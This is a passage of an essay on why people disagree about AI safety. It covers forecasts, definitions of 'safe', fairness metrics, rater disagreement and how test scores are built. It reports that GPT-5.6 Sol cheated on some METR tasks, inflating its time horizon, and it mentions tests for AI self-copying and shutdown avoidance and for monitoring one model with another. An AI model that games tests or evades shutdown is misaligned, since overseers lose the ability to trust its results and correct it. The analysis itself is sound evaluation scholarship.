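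Even if Kahan is right about AI, the disagreement could still be empirical, just as the amount of oil in the ground doesn't depend on what oil companies would like to believe. People with no stake in the answer can still learn from the evidence, so Koçak and colleagues offer their method mainly to policymakers and onlookers, who may not have taken sides. They worry that disputes now based on forecasts and causes could become conflicts over identity and values, which would leave fewer people uncommitted.

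### Empirical but not soon

An empirical disagreement can also last a long time even when everyone is open to persuasion. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is an empirical question, but people who expect no catastrophe can't be proved right until 2100, and if one does happen, there may be nobody left to acknowledge that the other side was right.

The participants in the collaboration therefore looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about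 5%.

That figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one was, so a particular answer could have a much larger effect. In the institute's example, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average out at 25%, because nobody can expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Small expected changes are therefore not a sign that participants were refusing to listen. The institute points out that if one question were likely to bring them much closer, they would probably disagree less already.

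Most of these questions resolve in 2030, but some forecasts from the institute's earlier tournament can already be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four tests, where superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts had given them 24.6%. For example, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

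This is some evidence that superforecasters were too cautious about AI, but it is weak evidence about who is right about extinction. Across all the questions, including those on energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly linked to people's views on long-term risks. Progress in AI capabilities also wasn't a strong source of disagreement in the collaboration, where both groups already expected powerful AI this century. A sceptic can admit that machines learned mathematics faster than he expected and still doubt that they will develop dangerous goals.

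Some of the causal disagreements may be easier to resolve. Researchers can study whether particular training methods give AI systems unwanted goals, or whether one system can reliably catch another misbehaving, without waiting until 2100. But both sides would still have to judge how far the results apply to more capable systems, and they disagree about how to make that kind of judgement.

People can sometimes settle normative questions much faster than empirical ones. A parliament can vote on a limit this year even if its members never agree on why it is the right one. Governments deciding how quickly companies may develop AI will need to choose a threshold and a standard of proof long before anyone knows whose forecast for 2100 was correct.

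## Must the meaning of "safe" be settled before evidence can settle anything?

Perhaps governments should agree on what "safe" means before they choose a threshold or look at any evidence. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) write in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that every AI system "requires a consensus definition" of safety. Whether they are right depends on what the definition is supposed to be needed for.

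On a strong version of the definition-first view, people can't make any empirical progress on whether a system is safe until they agree on what "safe" means. The best argument for this is that testers have to know what to count before they can count it. The people who tested the medical chatbot found 6 dangerous answers and 40 cases of unhealthy dependence because they were looking for both. If one laboratory had counted injuries and another insults, nobody could have combined their results into a measure of safety, however many conversations each laboratory read.

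On a weak version of the view that the meaning must be settled first, people can learn a lot about a system without agreeing on what "safe" means, but they can't agree on whether it is safe. Assessors A and D both accept that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in about 3 of every 10,000 conversations. A's limit is 5 and D's is 1, so they reach different verdicts. More testing would give them a better estimate of the rate, but they already agree about that.

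### Knowing without defining

The strong version is old. In Plato's *Hippias Major*, Socrates recalls criticising some parts of speeches and praising others as beautiful. Somebody asked him how he could know which things were beautiful if he couldn't say what the beautiful is. He had no answer and went away angry with himself.

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this way of thinking the Socratic fallacy (quoted in Wolfsdorf 2020, *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*). Geach thought Socrates held that people can't know they are applying a term correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that collecting examples won't help them find one. Anyone who believes both has no way to start looking for the criterion. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use. He had once heard a philosopher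 refuse to accept that a proper name is a word until somebody gave a rigorous definition of "word".

A doctor who reads that the chatbot told someone with crushing chest pain to sleep it off can tell that the advice was dangerous without first defining "dangerous", let alone "safe". The argument for the strong version is right that testers have to agree on what to count, but they can agree on clear examples first and use them to work out a rule for less clear cases.

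Geach conceded that a discussion is bound to fail if people agree neither on clear examples nor on a criterion, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing. This could happen with "unhealthy dependence". One tester might mean a user who has stopped seeing friends in order to talk to the chatbot, and another might include anyone who wishes it good night. If neither accepts the other's examples, they shouldn't start counting cases of dependence yet.

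Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made the mistake. In another dialogue, *Laches*, before anyone has defined courage, he grants that soldiers who stand their ground are courageous. Some scholars therefore think he wanted definitions only for controversial cases. Wolfsdorf thinks the texts commit Socrates to the stronger principle. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* offers a different defence, arguing that Plato counted something as knowledge only if the person who claimed it could explain it. People without a definition could then still use examples to look for one, although they wouldn't strictly know that the examples were genuine. Testers don't need knowledge in that strict sense, only judgements reliable enough to count as evidence.

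Hilary Putnam gave another reason why people can use a word without defining it. In *Meaning and reference* (1973), he argued that every community has words that most people use without knowing how to identify what they apply to, relying instead on experts who do. He called this the division of linguistic labour. In one of his examples, as presented in the course notes *Putnam*, only metallurgists can tell aluminium from molybdenum, but everyone else can still talk about aluminium pans.

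Putnam also thought that samples could fix what some words refer to. People used "water" for whatever was the same kind of stuff as the liquid in their rivers and wells, and chemists later discovered what that stuff was. If people had needed to agree on a definition first, the chemists would have had nothing to discover.

"Safe" only partly fits this account. Patients and companies can defer to doctors about which advice is dangerous, and to statisticians about how often the chatbot gives it. But ladders, vaccines and airliners don't share a hidden chemistry from which we could learn what safety is. Metallurgists also agree on how to identify aluminium, whereas A and D are both supposed to be experts and have different limits. People can find the right limit by deferring to experts only if society has given some of those experts the job of choosing it.

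### True on every meaning

People can also agree on a verdict without choosing among the meanings they have in mind. Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, explains how. A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague word exact. For "tall", one might be "over 180 cm" and another "over 185 cm". On Fine's theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "he is tall" is true of a man of 200 cm, but neither true nor false of a man of 182 cm, who is tall on the first precisification and not on the second.

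A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one of every ten conversations would be unsafe by any limit people seriously propose. The actual chatbot does so in 3 of every 10,000, which is safe by A's limit but unsafe by D's, so the theory doesn't determine whether it is safe. The weak version of the definition-first view looks right in cases like this.

However, some sentences are true on every precisification even though their parts are not. One is "If a chatbot with 3 dangerous answers in 10,000 is safe, so is an otherwise identical one with 2." A and D can both accept this without agreeing on whether either chatbot is safe. Engineers can therefore often find out which of two versions of a system is safer before anyone has chosen a limit, but only if the better version is at least as good on every harm that somebody counts. If retraining cut dangerous advice from 3 to 2 in 10,000 but raised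 dependence from 20 to 40, A would call the new version safer and B wouldn't.

The theory needs a list of admissible precisifications, and people may disagree about what belongs on it. If the list includes a definition on which only a system with no risk is safe, then no system is safe on every precisification. The boundary of the list is also vague, just as there is no sharp line between men who are clearly tall and men who are borderline. But people can agree that a limit of one death per conversation is absurd without agreeing on the right limit, so they need to agree on much less than they would to settle on a single definition.

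The same thing can happen when people disagree about the facts rather than the limit. For example, one sceptic about AI risk said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of catastrophe were both far too high.

### Sixty errors in 200,000 conversations

Suppose the company's testers read ten times as many conversations. They find dangerous advice in 60 of 200,000, so the rate is still 3 in 10,000. The one-sided 95% bounds narrow from 1.3 and 5.9 in 10,000 in the first test to about 2.4 and 3.7. The table shows what people with different limits can conclude from each test.

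| Limit (per 10,000) | 6 errors in 20,000 | 60 errors in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above the limit | Above the limit |
| 2 | Unresolved | Above the limit |
| 3 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 4 | Unresolved | Below the limit |
| 5 | Unresolved | Below the limit |
| 6 | Below the limit | Below the limit |

Assessor C, who shares A's limit of 5 but wants the upper bound to be below it, now agrees with A that the chatbot is safe, because the upper bound is well under 5. People with limits of 2 and 4 also learn something, although the first will conclude that the chatbot is unsafe and the second that it is safe. None of them had to agree on what "safe" means first. D still calls the chatbot unsafe, and ten million conversations at the same rate would only raise the lower bound to about 2.9.

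Testers can report that the chatbot is safe by any limit above 3.7 and unsafe by any limit below 2.4. Alexandrova, who studies the science of well-being, objected to such conditional statements because scientists can't try out every definition. Testers can do so for a limit on a single scale, since two numbers cover every limit outside a narrow gap, but not for harms, because nobody has a complete list of what someone might count as one.

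A and D may also come to agree without changing their limits. If the company improves the chatbot and testers find only 10 dangerous answers in another 200,000 conversations, the upper bound will be about 0.85 in 10,000, and A, C and D will all call the chatbot safe. B will still object until the company deals with the dependence. A and D needed a shared limit only while the results fell between their two limits, so even the weak version is false as a general claim.

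### Agreeing without a theory

Judges face this problem all the time, because they have to decide cases together while disagreeing about justice. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that they manage by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on the result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper theory unsettled. People can support a 60 mph speed limit, and agree that Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of punishment. They can also agree to protect endangered species, some because they think people have duties to nature and others because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine.

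Sunstein quotes Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote the US sentencing guidelines relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme. Breyer said the commission couldn't work one out because there were good arguments for opposing positions. He suggested ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, asking your friends to do the same, and seeing whether the lists match.

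A health regulator could adopt the nurses' rate of 5 in 10,000 as its limit in this way. One board member might support it because patients would otherwise call the nurses, so a chatbot that does as well leaves them no worse off. Another might think it unfair to hold a machine to a stricter standard than a person. They would agree about the limit and the chatbot without agreeing on what makes a risk acceptable. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds that people who get stuck on an abstraction tend to move to something more particular, whereas on the definition-first view they should settle the abstraction first.

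He admits that such agreements have disadvantages. One here is that the agreement may not last. If the nurses started making half as many mistakes, the first board member would want a stricter limit for the chatbot, and the second might not. B and D have even less in common, since they both reject the chatbot but don't share even a modest reason.

Sunstein also describes the opposite case, in which people agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should provide "a margin of safety" and leaving others to decide how wide it should be. A and D could likewise both accept the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and be no closer to agreeing on whether the chatbot is safe.

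Someone who holds the definition-first view can reply that a proper definition would include the limit. But then settling the meaning of "safe" means deciding how much risk to accept. Doing so is sensible when the results fall between two limits, but the decision is normative, and studying the word won't help anyone make it.

### How a measurement exposed two meanings of "fair"

In the argument over COMPAS, people measured first and discovered the ambiguity afterwards. COMPAS is a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated black defendants low risk about half as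 often as white defendants.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS treated the groups equally, because black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both could be true at once.

Her proof uses four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

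In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the tool correctly rates N × p × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of people wrongly rated high risk. Dividing the result by N × (1 − p), the number who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

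Suppose two groups have the same PPV of 0.6 and the same FNR of 0.35, but 50% of one group reoffends and 40% of the other does. With 3,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend, rated high risk | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Don't reoffend, rated high risk | 650 | 520 |
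| Don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, yet an innocent member of the first group is about one and a half times as likely to get a high-risk rating as an innocent member of the second. In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff she used, not only at ProPublica's, which critics had objected to because it counted any score of 5 or more as high risk.

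*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates, or if the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) adds another measure, the rate of high-risk ratings relative to the rate of reoffending, which was higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

How much the inequality matters depends partly on how courts use the ratings. If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, people in the first group who would never have reoffended would serve about 53 days more on average than their counterparts in the second. Chouldechova points out that some such tools help officials decide whom to support, in which case a high-risk rating may be a benefit.

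Defining a term before looking at the evidence can hide a problem as well as clarify one. If ProPublica and Northpointe had needed to agree on the meaning of "fair" before looking at the data, they might still not have agreed. They might also have chosen a definition that required both equal error rates and equal predictive value, which hardly any real tool can satisfy when the base rates differ. Or they might have chosen Northpointe's definition, and then nobody would have had much reason to calculate the error rates.

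But the figures didn't settle whether COMPAS is fair. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and philosophers still argue about it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for instance, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. People who disagree now know which kinds of equality they have to choose between, and that in practice they can't have them all.

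### Is "safe" simply vague?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz think the trouble with "safe" is vagueness. The classic example is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep going, eventually no heap is left. Similarly, one more dangerous answer in a million conversations never seems to make a safe chatbot unsafe, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice every time clearly isn't safe. They describe three accounts of vagueness and link each to a way of developing AI.

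| Account | Where the boundary is | What it suggests to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a sharp one, but we don't know where | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | The world doesn't contain one | Let people refuse a system outright |
| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever a community agrees to put it | Adopt measures and standards for equitable outcomes |

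Developers who follow the first approach try to discover what risk is acceptable by observing people's choices and building a mathematical model of their preferences. Dobbe and his co-authors object that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and that collecting enough data may require surveillance. Those who take the second approach think human values are too varied for any specification to capture, so some critics oppose almost every use of facial recognition. But rejecting a system doesn't show what a better one would look like. In the third approach, different communities write their own standards, as the ancient Persians and Romans might have drawn the line for "heap" in different places. People must then still decide which standard to use whenever a system affects more than one community.

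The philosophy is only loosely linked to the engineering. Someone can believe that "safe" has a sharp boundary and that nobody could ever find it. Chalmers considers two people who hold the same view of "tall", agree on a man's height and still argue about whether he is tall. He classes their dispute as verbal, and watching how people behave wouldn't help them resolve it. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), even matches the accounts to different people than the later paper does. Both quote Mark Zuckerberg's guess that a mathematical law underlies human relationships, but the earlier paper uses it to illustrate semantic indeterminism and the later one uses it to illustrate epistemicism.

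Vagueness also doesn't explain every disagreement, since A's limit and D's limit are both exact. The 2019 paper discusses a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition system to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The system wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the system to accept less certain matches than Amazon recommends for such serious work.

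Dobbe and colleagues see this as a conflict between two ideas of protection, one that suits Amazon's private contracts and one that suits the public. That may be part of the disagreement. But anyone could repeat the test at the recommended setting, and researchers could find out which setting police officers use. These are empirical questions, and answering them might settle much of the dispute.

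The paper's most useful suggestion comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She thinks two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par", and people can still have reasons for choosing one. A strict limit for the chatbot would protect some patients from bad advice, while a looser one would give advice to others who would otherwise get none. If those limits are on a par, more evidence won't rank them, and whoever chooses one has to take responsibility for the choice.

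For this reason, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to return to the definition of "safe" as problems come up, rather than settle it before starting work. They also want the people a system affects to be able to object while developers are deciding what it is for, what it represents, how to optimise it and how to fit it into people's lives. If the objections persisted, developers might not build the system at all. Dobbe and colleagues therefore expect people to learn what they mean by "safe" partly from building and testing the system, even though their demand for a consensus definition sounds like the strong version of the definition-first view.

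### What has to come first

Testers need some shared examples of the harm they are looking for, as Geach said, but they don't need to settle the meaning of "safe" first. Shared examples are much harder to find for new harms such as dependence on a chatbot, where people's examples may not overlap, than for dangerous medical advice.

The weak version is right about cases where people must give a single verdict and the results fall between their limits or involve a harm that only some of them count. Even then, they can often avoid the word "safe", unless it appears in a law or a contract. A and D need a limit for this release, and they could set one by compromise or a vote while still disagreeing about what safety is.

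Measuring first, and arguing about limits only if the results make it necessary, would avoid many pointless arguments, but it would also let each side pick a limit that gives the verdict it wants. A company that already knows its chatbot makes 3 dangerous errors in 10,000 conversations can announce a limit of 5, and its critics can announce a limit of 1. This is a good reason to fix a limit before the results come in, but it would apply even if everyone had always meant the same thing by "safe".

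## What does disagreement about the standard do to safety tests?

Fixing a limit before a test doesn't stop people from arguing about the result, because the number they compare with the limit also depends on choices. Suppose the company and its critics agree in advance that the medical chatbot may give dangerous advice in at most 5 of every 10,000 conversations. Five doctors read each of the 20,000 test conversations. In 6 conversations, at least three doctors call the advice dangerous, and in another 30, only one or two do. The chatbot passes with a rate of 3 in 10,000 if the majority decides, but fails with a rate of 18 in 10,000 if one doctor's judgment is enough.

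Anyone who builds a safety test has to define what it measures, choose the cases, label the answers, score them and summarise the scores. People who disagree about the standard can get different results at each step.

### What is the test supposed to measure?

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or personality directly, so they infer them from answers to questions. They call such a property a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea to computer systems and pointed out that even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to count hair and shoes, and whether to measure a wheelchair user sitting or standing.

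Jacobs and Wallach distinguished two kinds of dispute about a measure. When people understand the construct in the same way but disagree about how to measure it, they should examine the assumptions behind the measurement. When they understand the construct differently, they are arguing about values. Jacobs and Wallach thought recent debates over mathematical definitions of fairness, like the one over COMPAS, were about values. Conducting these debates in mathematics made it hard for the people affected to take part.

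Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, which are easy to illustrate with the medical chatbot.

| Level | For the medical chatbot |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | "Safe" |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition tied to things people can observe | Advice that would delay urgent treatment if the patient followed it |
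| Measurement instruments: the procedures for applying the definition | Grading instructions, five doctors and a rule for combining their labels |
| Measurements | 6 in 20,000 |

Patients could argue about the second level, but they would struggle to find the value judgements in grading instructions and computer code. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have reached different answers.

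Wallach and colleagues want each test to have an explicit definition, which testers may revise as they go. This advice is easy to confuse with the definition-first view, but it doesn't require everyone to agree on the definition. A and B could each write a definition and run a valid test, one for dangerous advice and the other for both dangerous advice and dependence.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Tests of alignment, such as those of "harmlessness", often had this problem. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct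 validity).

The review covered tests of reasoning and programming as well as safety, so these figures aren't specific to safety tests. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two of them examined the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

A chatbot can also do well on one definition of safety and badly on another. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop defined safety in terms of the system's own states, its resistance to attackers, or the people who deal with it. Under the last kind of definition, some considered a model unsafe if it gave a correct answer for the wrong reasons. The medical chatbot could be unsafe in this sense even if it passed every test of its advice.

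### Which cases go into the test?

No test can include every possible conversation. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, about 12% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27% used such data for some of their items. Such data can mislead people even when the definition is good. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on its questions doesn't show how well the model handles larger numbers.

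Suppose 1 in 100 of the medical chatbot's conversations is about an emergency, and it gives dangerous advice only in those. If its overall rate of dangerous advice is 3 in 10,000, testers who draw conversations at random will report that rate, testers who use only emergencies will report 300 in 10,000, and both will be correct. How often patients have emergencies is an empirical question, but somebody has to decide whether the limit should apply to all patients together or to the ones in most danger.

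Some researchers who study disagreement about safety collect conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and others pick borderline cases. Their results therefore show how people disagree about hard cases, and probably exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary ones.

### Who says that an answer is unsafe?

Developers usually ask three to five people to label each conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to make a chatbot say something unsafe. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

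The company's own safety experts also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the majority's in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer who used the experts' labels would therefore count far more conversations as unsafe than one who relied on the majority.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much the word "unsafe" covered. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" was enough to label it unsafe. Some questions were about serious harm and hatred, but others were about whether the chatbot had taken a political side or promoted a brand. Someone who thinks advertising isn't a safety issue would count fewer conversations as unsafe from the same answers.

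In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied how people's safety ratings vary with their backgrounds. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. When choosing the images, they favoured ones on which earlier raters had disagreed.

The average differences between groups were small. When raters were asked how harmful they themselves found an image, women tended to give higher scores than men, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The first two figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, so the scores depend on the wording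 of the question as well as on who answers it.

Small differences can still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images chosen for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that the other panels would probably have passed. Raters trained in the safety policy also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so their training or their backgrounds could explain the misses.

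In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings. Raters' personal traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers also considered how those traits combined. The requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so their content was bound to matter a lot. Demographic groups may also be a poor guide to what individuals think. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than their demographic group does.

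Li and colleagues' raters tended to give higher scores to requests involving crime or harm to children, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm. If similar raters judged the medical chatbot, they might take dangerous advice about chest pain more seriously than the dependence B worries about.

### A mistake, an unclear rule or a different value?

Aroyo and colleagues admitted that they couldn't fully separate sincere disagreement from careless rating. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to do so using the same conversations. They distinguished three sources of disagreement, each with a different remedy. Raters who misunderstand the task need better training, unclear instructions need rewriting, and differences in values call for discussion of whose view should count.

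A language model recorded what each conversation contained, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. For each rater, the researchers then fitted a simple set of rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

Some people marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough, so Oesterling and colleagues blamed the instructions for this disagreement.

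Researchers attributed differences between demographic groups' safety ratings to values. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college degree tended to call this unsafe, and those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. But the two groups may have disagreed about facts. The first may have expected the advice to keep somebody from seeing a doctor, and the second may have thought that tea does no harm. The three sources leave out disagreement about what an answer will cause. Researchers could look for it by giving both groups the same medical information and asking them again.

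The method also can't show whether a rater who marks the whole conversation misread the instructions or understood and rejected them. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between unclear instructions and different values is blurry, because clarifying an instruction often requires a value judgement. For example, adding "changing the subject counts as safe" would clear up the ambiguity by adopting the experts' view.

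Detailed instructions can still make labels more consistent, particularly when language models apply them. In all three categories of harm tested in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models working from the same written rules agreed unanimously more often than three human raters did. But raters can agree on labels that lack construct validity, meaning that the labels don't measure safety. If the medical chatbot's grading instructions said that advice is dangerous only if it recommends a lethal dose, the raters might never disagree, and they would all pass the answer that told someone with crushing chest pain to sleep it off.

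### What does a majority vote throw away?

When doctors' labels are combined by majority vote, a conversation that one doctor in five called dangerous gets the same label as one that no doctor did. This does no harm if the dissenting doctor clicked the wrong button, but if she recognised a rare condition that the others missed, the vote discards the most useful label.

Suppose the doctors cast 24 votes for "dangerous" in the 6 conversations where they had a majority, and 36 in the other 30. That makes 60 votes for "dangerous" out of 100,000.

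| How the labels are combined | Rate per 10,000 | Verdict with a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 3 | Pass |
| Average share of votes | 6 | Fail |
| One doctor is enough | 18 | Fail |

Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups followed rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority had called safe. A model trained on the majority's labels wouldn't learn that these groups objected. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that any of these groups can get a conversation flagged. But their rules can only make a conversation count as less safe, so adding groups can only make the standard stricter. People who think chatbots already refuse too much would have no say in the standard. This approach may be right for dangerous medical advice, but choosing it is a value judgement about whether missing an unsafe conversation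 is worse than flagging a safe one.

Another option is to keep all the labels. *STABLEVAL* (2026) describes several recent methods that do this instead of looking for a single correct answer. A report on the chatbot could show that in 30 conversations a minority of the doctors saw a danger. Readers could then apply their own rule, or ask what worried those doctors.

Developers can also try to predict how a particular person would judge an answer. Li and colleagues found that personalised predictions were more accurate than those that treated everyone alike. Personalised predictions could help a chatbot adapt its jokes to each user. They wouldn't help much with questions about chest pain, because bad advice can kill a patient even if the patient finds it acceptable.

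Evidence can also help people choose a rule. Wallach and colleagues recommend, among other checks, testing for predictive validity, which is whether a measurement predicts other outcomes it should be related to. Researchers could follow the patients in a trial of the chatbot and see who ended up in hospital. If the conversations that worried only one doctor led to emergencies about as often as those that worried most of the doctors, that would be a good reason not to let the majority decide.

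### Does failing count as being safe?

Testers have to decide how to score a system that tries to do something harmful and fails. For example, a user might ask an AI agent that operates a phone to send a threatening message, and the agent might open the wrong app and get stuck. If the testers can only choose between "safe" and "unsafe", they will probably call this safe, since nobody received a threat. A more capable version that sent the message would then look less safe, although both versions tried to do what the user asked.

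*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) avoids this by giving failed actions a separate label, unless they do something unsafe along the way. This lets testers separate the harm an agent does today from the harm it might do once it becomes more competent. People who know both may still disagree about which to report as the agent's safety score.

METR had to make a similar choice in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks.

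| How cheating is scored | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours |
| Attempts with cheating are discarded | 71 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest, although all three come from the same tests. METR didn't regard any of them as robust. If a company had promised extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, it would have to take them under two of these scoring rules but not the third. People could therefore agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether the promise applied.

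The most useful figure depends on the question. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is worthless to them. Someone worried about what the model might do against its developers' wishes has less reason to ignore results it got by breaking the rules. But counting every cheat as a success may exaggerate the model's ability, since finding a flaw in a test can be much easier than doing the task. Discarding those attempts gives a fair estimate only if, without cheating, the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest.

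### Putting the argument in writing

Developers in transport and energy set out their evidence in a safety case, and an AI company could do the same. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the medical chatbot, the main claim might be: "When adults ask it about their symptoms, it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 conversations." The developer would then have to show that:

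- the test conversations resemble those that patients will have;
- the doctors recognise dangerous advice when they see it;
- chance is unlikely to explain why the measured rate is below the limit;
- patients will use the version that the doctors tested.

This makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Someone who thinks the test was too tame will reject the first supporting claim, and someone who distrusts majority votes will reject the second. C would reject the third until he saw more conversations. D can accept all four and the main claim, because her objection is to the limit of 5. B can accept them too, because none of them mentions dependence.

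A safety case therefore doesn't settle which harms the main claim should cover, how low the limit should be or how much evidence is enough. The definition of safety left the same choices open. Critics can find these choices in a safety case only if its main claim is specific. If the claim is just that the chatbot is "acceptably safe", A and D can both accept every piece of evidence and not know why they reach different conclusions.

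Numbers in a safety case can also hide large differences. In an example risk assessment, Khlaaf rates the danger that a language model's biased output will harm people as "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Two systems could both be in this category even if one was almost 100 times as likely to cause harm as the other.

Khlaaf also warns against treating software like hardware. Engineers can measure how often a part breaks down at random, but software fails because of its design, and will usually fail again in the same conditions. If the medical chatbot misunderstands one common way of describing chest pain, it may give bad advice to nearly everyone who uses those words. Their risk would be far higher than the average of 3 in 10,000, and that average could rise sharply if the chatbot became popular in a region where people talk that way. So a developer needs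 good evidence that the test conversations resemble real ones, and has to keep checking after the release.

### Don't comparisons need a single standard?

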